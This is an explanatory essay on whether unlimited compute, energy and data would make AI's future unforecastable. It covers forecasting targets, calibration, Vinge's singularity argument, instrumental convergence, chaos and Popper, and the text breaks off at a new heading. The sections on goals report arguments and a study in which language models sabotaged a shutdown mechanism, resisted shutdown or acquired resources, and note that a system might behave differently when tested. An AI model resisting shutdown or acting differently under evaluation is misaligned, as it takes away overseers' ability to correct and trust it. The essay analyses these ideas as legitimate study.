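# Would unlimited compute, energy and data make the future of AI unforecastable?

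## What do unlimited resources and an unforecastable future mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents depend on computing power, the electricity that runs it, and data to learn from. All three are scarce and expensive, and forecasters infer a good deal about the pace of AI from how fast the supply grows. It is less clear what they could infer if the scarcity ended, and some writers think it would be very little. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later doubted that people could see beyond it. The answer depends on what is meant by "unlimited" and "unforecastable", since each has more than one meaning.

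### What AI developers spend

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in training, the developer feeds the network large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. After training, the developer can give the model a question or task and have it compute an answer, which engineers call inference.

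Training a model and running it both use compute. The word can mean the chips, their speed, or the work they do. Here it means the work, counted in elementary arithmetic operations. Compute used at one stage can partly replace compute used at the other, because a model can make up for a smaller training run by trying many answers or reasoning at length before it settles on one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but may take only 10^24, a hundredth as many, in a model that does more work on each question.

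Unlimited energy would matter to AI development roughly to the extent that it let developers run more chips, or run them more cheaply. A power station adds nothing to an AI system if there are no chips to power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI, counts electricity as part of compute, together with chips and data centres.

Two developers with the same compute can get different results if one has better methods. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it triples their effective compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years,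 raw compute grew ten-million-fold and better algorithms multiplied that by more than ten thousand. By that estimate, effective compute grew more than a hundred-billion-fold.

The two factors being multiplied are not fully independent, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The value of a better method can therefore depend on how much compute is available, so a large increase in compute could raise both factors at once.

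Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the supply of good public text will run out some time between 2026 and 2032. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts such human data with experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting and observing the results. Its example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and then produced a hundred million of its own. The supply of experience isn't fixed, but every attempted proof takes compute, and outside mathematics an attempt may also take a long time. Software can check a proof quickly, but a drug trial lasts years however many chips one owns.

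### Abundance and infinity

In everyday use, an unlimited resource is an abundant one. People have so much of it that something else runs out first, and having more would change nothing. How much is enough depends on what people are trying to do. An AI researcher in the mid-2010s would probably have called ten million times the compute of the day unlimited. The field's compute has since grown by about that much, and a lack of compute still holds developers back. According to Gan, serving paying customers, research on stronger models and research on safety all compete for the same chips.

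Theorists sometimes imagine an infinite computer so they can ignore cost and ask what would still be difficult. This can be illuminating, but it can also produce nonsense when someone puts infinity into a formula meant for finite amounts. With one setting of Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed, and infinite compute makes research infinitely fast. This result follows from the square root and tells us little about a real laboratory, where experiments take time and somebody has to think of them.

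If compute became abundant, skilled research work might well be the next thing to run short, and AI systems could supply some of that work too. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. If this loop makes progress faster and faster, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines its speed by how long it lasts, with minutes or days counting as fast and decades or centuries as slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year.

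### Six things one might forecast

"The future of AI" is not a single quantity. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists from the moment when people deploy it widely, and both from the moment when it measurably changes society. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. A somewhat finer division gives six targets, listed here roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

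1. Input trends, such as the compute that goes into the largest training runs. For leading models it has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010, by the figures that Sarma and colleagues collect.
2. Test performance. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the best models went from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its size, data and compute, help with this kind of forecast. A test stops being informative once every model gets nearly everything right.
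3. Dates of milestones. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047. The same later survey also asked about full automation of labour, which sounds similar, and got a median of 2116.
4. Speed after a milestone. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, an estimate of 1.5 years between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other researchers expect a decade or more between AI that can automate research and AI far beyond human ability.
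5. Particular inventions or actions. Ten years ago a forecaster could have extrapolated the efficiency of AI software quite well without any idea that the transformer was coming, or that it would supply much of the gain. Vinge's doubts bear most directly on this target.
6. Effects on the world. American manufacturing waited two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity for sector-wide productivity gains. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. People disagree about which of these is the better guide to AI.

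The order is rough, and a vague effect ("companies will write more software") is easier to foresee than a precise date. But it agrees with how Sarma and colleagues rate the signals forecasters use: high for compute trends, medium for scaling laws, and low for specific dates and economic forecasts. Those ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate its predictions have been.

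The targets also depend on one another, which is why unlimited resources cause problems for forecasters. One way to forecast the date of human-level AI, used in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, is to estimate how much compute it would require and when effective compute will reach that amount. Given unlimited compute, such a model would simply return the date the compute arrives. Abundance would remove the steadiest trend that forecasters have. They would need to forecast the next constraint instead, probably from a much shorter record.

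### What "unforecastable" can mean

In the mildest sense, a future is unforecastable when an honest forecast of it covers a wide range of outcomes. One guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold each year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Even this wide forecast gives little probability to AI software having stopped improving.

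Extreme sensitivity to small differences is a separate problem. Suppose an unnoticed error of one part in a million doubles every month. After twenty months it is as large as the quantity being forecast, and measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten months. Weather behaves somewhat like this. A loop of AI self-improvement might be sensitive in a related way, near a threshold. In the model researchers usually use, as Epoch AI describes it, the loop explodes if the returns to research effort are greater than 1 and otherwise fizzles out. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so a small error in estimating the returns could reverse the forecast.

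A forecast can also fail because nobody had listed the actual outcome as a possibility. If a forecaster divides 100 percent among five scenarios, a sixth gets no probability. The forecaster can reserve ten percent for "something else", and that figure may prove about right, but nobody can prepare for an unspecified outcome. When people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model, the situation is usually called deep uncertainty.

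The strongest claim is that no forecasting method could succeed even in principle, however good its data or fast its computers. A poor track record cannot establish this, because past forecasters may just have been bad at their job. Disagreement among experts cannot establish it either, because it is evidence that the range of plausible outcomes is wide. The claim needs a separate argument, such as a proof that making the forecast would lead to a contradiction.

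### How a wide forecast can be a good one

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30 percent of the days to which she gave a 30 percent chance of rain. The best-known score for such forecasts comes from the United States Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that forecasters could not game. In its modern form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

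(1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

where n is the number of forecasts, f is the probability stated for the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and complete certainty that is wrong every time scores 1. (Brier's own version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, which exactly doubles the numbers.)

Brier worked through ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said "30 percent" every time would have been off by 0.7 on the three wet occasions and by 0.3 on the seven dry ones, for a score of (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. On the modern scale the alternatives compare as follows:

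| Forecast of rain | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The real forecaster, who varied the probability | 0.095 |
| 30 percent every time | 0.21 |
| 50 percent every time | 0.25 |
| 0 percent every time | 0.30 |

The person who always says 30 percent cannot tell a wet day from a dry one, but still scores better than the person who confidently predicts dry weather and is right seven times out of ten, because squared error penalizes false certainty heavily. Brier wrote that someone who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

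Extra width makes a forecast worse, as the real forecaster's much better score shows. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp, or narrow, as calibration allows. They simulated 10,000 rounds in which one forecaster knew the current conditions and another knew only the long-run average and spread. Both were honest about what they knew, and a standard calibration check could not distinguish them, but the less informed forecaster's distributions were about 1.4 times as wide and therefore less useful.

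By this standard, Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold is a good forecast if ranges made in the same way contain the truth about 80% of the time and nobody can make narrower ranges that are right as often. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues point out that there are none for the arrival of AGI. A forecaster with a good record on short-term, well-defined questions may also be poorly calibrated on a long-term, vague one. We can't yet tell whether a range of several decades for AGI's arrival is too narrow or the best forecast anyone can make.

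## Can people predict what a more intelligent system will do?

The best-known argument that some forecasts must fail in principle is that people may be unable to predict what much more intelligent AI systems would do, however much data they collect. The argument goes back to Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993, though neither stated it in the strict form now common.

### Where the argument comes from

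*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later researchers modeled this idea mathematically, and an explosion does not always occur in their models.

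Good thought people could predict some things about the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, expected his own theory of the brain to explain part of its behaviour, and thought it would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess about neural circuitry has held up well. He declined to predict only the later machines, because ultraintelligent machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

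Vinge had trouble predicting a more intelligent mind when he wrote fiction. In the 1960s he published a story about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, and he later tried to write something close to a sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, opens with this anecdote.

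In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called its arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an "opaque wall" across the future. He argued mainly by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" simulations in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would, he argued, leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the animals.

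Vinge distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is of human quality but runs very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He thought guesses about the world after the singularity should be based on strong superhumanity. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described events in that world as "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

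None of this amounts to a proof. The step that makes the argument look like one, about predicting the moves of a better player, is missing from the 1993 essay and comes from later writers. With that step added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who could predict every move of a better player could play as well as that player.
2. Superhuman minds will by definition outplay people, so people will be unable to predict their every move.
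3. Once superhuman minds exist, their decisions will drive events.
4. People who cannot predict the decisions that drive events cannot predict the events.
5. Therefore, once superhuman minds exist, people cannot predict events.

### Predicting every move

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* defends the opening step with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it did. Its programmers could not play nearly that well, so in building it they gave up the ability to foresee its moves. The general principle is that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) offers a formal proof of a similar claim, that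 nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system.

As a reader of the Arbital article objected, anyone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get the exact move, though only slowly. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle is about people who work without machine aid and must answer in time for the prediction to be useful. A forecaster with a copy of the program and an equally fast computer could run the copy first and see the move.

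Abundant compute would make it easier to forecast what a system will do by running a copy of it, but the copy needs the same inputs as the original. In chess, the input is the position on the board. For an AI system that reads the news and negotiates with strangers, the inputs depend on the state of the world, which the forecaster would also have to predict.

The principle rules out predicting every move, but a weaker player can still predict well enough to be useful. A forecaster who sees that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves can give each a 5 percent chance and be perfectly calibrated, though such a forecast doesn't favor any move over another. A decent club player can do better, since strong players often have only one sensible reply to a capture.

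How much a more intelligent system can surprise people depends on the domain. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot anticipate all the strategies open to it. No player is uncontainable at noughts and crosses. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Chess has too many possible games for people to anticipate every strategy, and nobody knows perfect play. Still, a chess program can surprise people only by which legal move it chooses, because the rules fix the legal moves in each position. A beginner can list those moves, and no discovery in physics could add to them.

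Outside such games, the list itself is incomplete. Arbital gives the example of a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand piping in cold river water but not a drawing of an air conditioner, even if they studied it carefully, because they would lack the facts about gases and heat that explain why it works. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win with options that people did not imagine and would not recognize as good in advance. This is another case of the unlisted outcome, and it is a more serious problem for forecasters than predicting Deep Blue's moves.

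A narrow domain makes an agent easier to predict only while the agent stays inside it. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a game-playing program that uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. This is far-fetched for a program that plays noughts and crosses, but less so for an AI agent with internet access and a budget.

An agent can surprise people without being smarter than they are, because it may search among options that people find hard to handle. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description, so an odd solution from an AI system is weak evidence that the system is superhuman.

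### Whether superhuman minds would drive events

Vinge expected superhuman minds to take over the course of events because of competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a government which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a fair reason to expect somebody to build and use such minds, but a weaker reason to expect their decisions to determine everything else.

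In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay, and Vinge answered them. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected some "resistive term", a friction in the world, to keep any singularity from running away. Vinge thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on everyone else's. He agreed more with the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had compared the relationship between superhumans and humans to that between humans and bacteria. People are far cleverer than bacteria but have never come close to dominating them. Vinge agreed that people and superhuman minds might coexist in much the same way, and that Nielsen had identified clear goals no intelligence could reach.

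Such physical limits support some forecasts about any future. No probe launched in 2100 will reach a star ten light years away before 2110, whoever designs it. It is harder to say how much of ordinary life would stay outside the control of superhuman minds, and neither Vinge nor his critics had much evidence on this.

### Predicting the outcome without the moves

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who cannot predict a better player's moves can still predict something about the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any given position he would guess the same move for both. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he can make the testable prediction that the game will probably end in one of the many positions that count as a win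 for Kasparov.

The essay also gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict any of the turns, but you are confident enough of the destination to get in the car. You need to believe that the friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads, even if you do not know where in the city the drive begins.

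Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure that it will reach its goal. For example, as a chess program improves, an amateur gets worse at guessing its next move but more confident of losing to it.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that Vingean uncertainty is an ordinary feature of control systems, and that forecasters have long relied on it. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat turns the heating on and off to hold that temperature, so the temperature is steadier than the heating.

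A thought experiment on Arbital shows that you can predict the outcome of a chess game against a stronger player without being able to predict its moves. Suppose you write down, for every position, the probability you would give to each of Deep Blue's possible moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any single position you have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

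Suppose that in each position you put 5 percent of your probability on moves that are in fact blunders, because you can't tell them from brilliant moves. RandomBlue then has a 0.95^40, or about 13 percent, chance of playing forty moves without a blunder. Deep Blue may also play moves you thought unlikely as often as you predicted, but the ones it plays are mostly brilliant. So when Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect the game to go worse for you than you had thought, and when RandomBlue makes one, you should expect it to go better.

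A person with unlimited mental computing power could work out every possible game, so their beliefs about the moves would determine their beliefs about the result. People cannot do this, so they can know something about the result that their probabilities for each move do not capture. An event can therefore be predictable even when the decisions behind it are unpredictable.

Unpredictable moves with a predictable result don't by themselves show intelligence, though. One commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that you can't predict the next move of an opponent who plays completely at random either, but you can be fairly confident of winning. A skilled player's surprising moves make its opponent more likely to lose.

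The reply also requires knowing how strong the agent is compared with whatever opposes it. An amateur playing Deep Blue could safely have predicted a loss, but the result of Kasparov's 1997 match was not safely predictable, since he had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 match by only 3½–2½. If several AI systems of similar ability worked towards conflicting goals, Vingean uncertainty would let us predict that each would pursue its goal well, but not which would succeed.

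### How much Vinge conceded

Vinge had already weakened his claim in the 1998 exchange, ten years before Yudkowsky's essay. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level powers of abstraction could understand higher minds at least in general terms. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. He went on speculating about superhumans, partly because it was fun and partly because he thought people's lives would depend on it if the transition was slow.

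Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took this as settling most of the disagreement about knowability, leaving the question of timing. He expected most thoughtful people to accept that our descendants in a billion years might be very hard for us to imagine. But Vinge was proposing a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson did not think he had given an analysis to support that timing.

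The comparison with insects and flatworms also leaves room for some prediction. Finney (1998), a programmer who joined the discussion, pointed out that insects predict people rather well at the level of detail that concerns them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps protect them from humans with nets. Lice and cockroaches have thrived near people without understanding them. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some simple things about far greater minds.

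A weakness of the analogy is that insects evolved their instincts over a very long history of deaths, while people have no comparable history with superhuman minds and would have to get their simple predictions from theory. The insects' instincts already worked against large animals in general before humans appeared, but they did not prepare insects for pesticides.

### When nobody knows the goal

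Yudkowsky can predict that his friend will reach the airport because he knows the friend wants to get there. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. The developers of a neural network choose only which results its training rewards, and more than one goal may fit those results equally well.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles skilfully, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. An observer who had watched only the training would have confidently predicted that the agents would go for the coin, and would have been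 right about their competence but wrong about the outcome.

One can try to infer a system's goal from its past behaviour. Arbital suggests that if a short description fits the consequences of an agent's past actions, it may be the agent's goal, and similar consequences can be expected in future. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training equally well, and moving the coin in a test distinguishes the two. But for an AI system in the open world, nobody can list all the descriptions that tests would need to distinguish, and a system that recognized a test might behave differently in it.

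### Predictions that do not need the goal

Some behaviour may be useful for almost any goal, so we might be able to predict it without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carried electrical power efficiently between its parts, even if we had no idea what the power was for.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this reasoning to AI. He argued that even a robot designed only to play good chess would resist shutdown, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. Being switched off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it find better moves. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general idea instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent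 agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The aims he listed are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

Bostrom cautioned that instrumental convergence predicts the kinds of things an agent will pursue but not the actions it will take, since a superintelligence could find ways to get money or safety that no person would think of. This is like Vingean uncertainty, except that the predictable outcome is gaining resources rather than winning.

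*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) contains the main formal result. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues studied agents that move between states and receive a reward in each. They defined a state's power as, roughly, how well an ideal agent could do from there on average over many possible goals. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

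Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks these ten states in random order, the shutdown state will come first one time in ten, so the agent will prefer to stay on nine times in ten. With 99 alternatives, it will prefer to stay on 99 times in 100. The agent does not need to value survival for its own sake, because staying on gives it more final states to choose from.

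The result depends on how the goals are distributed, and developers do not choose goals at random. If they train a system to accept shutdown and the training works, the nine-in-ten figure does not apply to that system. The theorem also describes agents that maximize their reward perfectly, and Turner has since argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that networks trained with rewards do not necessarily end up pursuing reward.

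*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) challenges the instrumental convergence thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are random and examining which choices would then be rational. Gallow found that a rational agent would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the rest of Bostrom's list, which includes gathering resources. If Gallow is right, a forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's goals can still predict something about its behaviour, but less than Omohundro and Bostrom thought.

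Experiments on language models give the idea some support. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that several models sometimes sabotaged a mechanism that would shut them down before they finished a simple task, even when explicitly told to leave it alone. Omohundro had predicted this sort of behaviour seventeen years earlier, without knowing how language models would work. But the rate of sabotage varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions, and he could not have predicted it from his argument. The models might also have learned the behaviour from human writing or from training that rewarded finished tasks, in which case his prediction was right partly for the wrong reason.

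Forecasts about resources also depend on scarcity. An agent gains nothing from more compute than it can use, so if compute and energy became abundant, the argument for instrumental convergence would no longer give it a reason to take them from anyone. A forecaster who accepts that argument should then expect competition for whatever runs short next, perhaps land, laboratory time or people's cooperation.

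## Do new knowledge, chaos and undecidability limit every forecast?

Some arguments against forecasting would hold even if no machine ever became more intelligent than people. They concern discoveries that nobody has made yet, small errors that grow, and types of questions that no computer program can answer in every case. All start from sound observations or proofs, but people sometimes draw broader conclusions than these support.

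### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *The Poverty of Historicism*, set out to refute historicism, his name for the view that social scientists should predict history by finding its laws or trends. Marxism was one of his main targets. The core of his argument runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
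3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second premise convincing in itself, since anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who used population growth and the farming knowledge of his day to predict mass starvation. Malthus could not have known how far later methods would raise harvests. A forecast can also become wrong because it adds to what people know. McDonough suggests that by publishing his account of capitalism's faults, Marx gave capitalists the chance to correct them.

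Popper admitted that none of this was a logical proof. He offered one in *The Open Universe*, crediting the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. He argued that no scientist or calculating machine can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, because the calculation finishes only after the event. He applied this result to predictors of any complexity, including a whole society of them. If he was right, more compute would not help, because a civilisation with larger computers would still be trying to forecast itself.

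The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books and found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". That limit does not rule out giving something a 30 percent chance, because such a forecast does not claim certainty.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a different objection, that the second premise is true only by definition. Nobody today can have "future knowledge" if the term means knowledge that nobody has today, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they cannot know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to. He is correct, but the students may still answer every question correctly. The article accepts that future discoveries will probably surprise people, as past ones did, but that is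 itself a fairly safe forecast about the growth of knowledge.

Popper's argument rules out stating a discovery in full before anyone makes it, but people can still estimate when a discovery will come, how fast a field will move or what no discovery will achieve. Before 2012, physicists did not know whether the Higgs boson existed, but they knew that its mass was probably above about 114 billion electronvolts, that indirect measurements suggested a value not far above that, and that a new collider in Geneva should settle the question within some years. They found the particle at 125 billion. Some limits are firmer because they have been proved. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, so no future inventor, human or machine, will find one that needs fewer.

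The physicists did so well because they knew from their theory what to look for. AI researchers had no comparable theory from which they could have anticipated the transformer.

Popper exempted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Vaden Masrani, a critic of long-range forecasting who admires Popper, defends such predictions in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*. He contrasts two forecasts by the Argentine president Javier Milei. Milei predicted an economic singularity at some unspecified time, which is the sort of prophecy Popper meant to exclude. He also predicted specific inflation figures if the government lifted its currency controls, and people could check that forecast. Masrani adds that if every prediction about people had to be wrong, a forecaster could reverse each one and be right.

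Masrani is much less tolerant of forecasts about superintelligence. Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that predicting dangerous AI differs from predicting climate change only in degree. Masrani replied in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* that astronomers and climate scientists rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasters rely on trends, which come to an end. Scaling laws are trends in this sense, despite their name. Sarma and colleagues call them remarkably consistent "within the deep learning paradigm", which leaves open whether they would hold under a different approach.

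Masrani's distinction is sound, but the two cases overlap more than he suggests. As Daniel pointed out, a forecast of the climate in 2100 also depends on future batteries, reactors and policies, which no physical law determines. Insurers price pensions using trends in life expectancy and allow for the chance that those trends will change. AI forecasters can also use a trend while assigning some probability to its ending.

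Popper's argument applies most strongly to one of the six forecast targets, particular inventions. It also applies to the dates of milestones, the speed of progress after them and the effects on the world, to the extent that these depend on ideas nobody has had yet. It applies little to next year's input trends or test scores. Abundant compute might even make the problem worse. If AI systems did ten years of research in one year, a forecast that would normally stay useful for ten years might be out of date after one.

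### Small errors that grow

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe, and so could calculate the whole future. Popper replied that nobody knows the present exactly, and that in some systems a tiny difference at the start leads to a very large difference later. Scientists now call such systems chaotic, and errors in them grow exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess.

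Weather is the standard example. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) says that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

Suppose an error in today's temperature doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once it is wrong by 3.2°C. An error of 0.1°C grows to 0.2°C after two days, 0.4°C after four and 3.2°C after ten. If e is the starting error in degrees, the forecast stays useful for 2 × log₂(3.2 / e) days.

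| Desired range of forecast | Largest starting error allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1°C |
| 20 days | 0.003°C |
| 30 days | 0.0001°C |
| 60 days | 0.000000003°C |

Each additional ten days of forecast requires measurements 32 times as precise. The real atmosphere is probably harder to forecast than this suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so successive improvements in precision add less and less time. If halving the error added two days the first time, one day the second time and half a day the third, and the gains kept halving, repeated improvements could never add more than four days in total.

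More compute lets a weather model divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes and make smaller numerical errors, but it can't supply measurements that nobody took. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range weather forecasts seem to have improved at a steady rate. They guess that this is because forecasters have applied exponentially more compute to a problem that gets exponentially harder.

Climate scientists can still make forecasts decades ahead because they forecast averages. Two simulations with slightly different starting points will soon produce different weather on any particular day. But in both, July in Paris will be warmer than January, because average temperatures depend mainly on sunlight, the oceans and the gases in the air, which small gusts of wind do not change. In simple chaotic systems, long-run statistics are often predictable even when individual events are not.

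Heninger and Johnson give two exceptions. Past averages are a poor guide when a chaotic system's statistics themselves change unpredictably over time, or when the system can settle into one of several patterns depending on how it starts.

Nobody has shown that AI development is chaotic in the mathematical sense. Showing this would require knowing the rules by which it moves from one state to the next and how fast errors grow. The difference between weather and climate, which consists of long-run averages, is still a useful comparison. An accident may decide which company releases a new kind of model first, while total spending on chips comes from many separate decisions, so the effects of accidents partly cancel out. On this view, chaos would mostly affect particular inventions and actions, exact dates, and effects on the world that depend on who acts first. It would have less effect on input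 trends and average test performance. The speed of progress after a milestone is harder to classify. If AI systems began to improve themselves, the process that produced the past averages would itself change. That case looks more like one of Heninger and Johnson's exceptions than like climate.

Chaos limits machines as well as people, and an article in The Conversation describes an argument that it would therefore prevent runaway AI. According to the argument, an intelligence has to anticipate the future to solve problems, so in a random and chaotic universe its predictions eventually stop improving, and so does its intelligence. The article also offers a possible reply, that the universe may only look random to us and a superintelligence might discover the hidden order. Discovering it would not be enough, because even in a fully deterministic chaotic system, small errors in measuring the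 starting state eventually ruin the forecast. But the original argument is also weak, because an agent can become more capable without forecasting further ahead, for example by reacting faster or preparing for more possible outcomes.

Similarly, readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that an expert pinball player can keep the ball within reach of the flippers without being able to predict where it will be after twenty bounces. Some chaotic systems are easier to steer than non-chaotic ones, because a small push has a large effect. In the 1980s NASA sent a spacecraft with little fuel to a comet by using the sensitivity of the spacecraft's path to the combined gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun.

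Steering a system takes repeated measurement and correction, and one reader noted that other agents making their own corrections could cancel a small push. But when a single agent has control, a forecaster who knows its goal may predict better from that goal, as with Vingean uncertainty, than by calculating how the system would behave if left alone.

### Questions about every possible program

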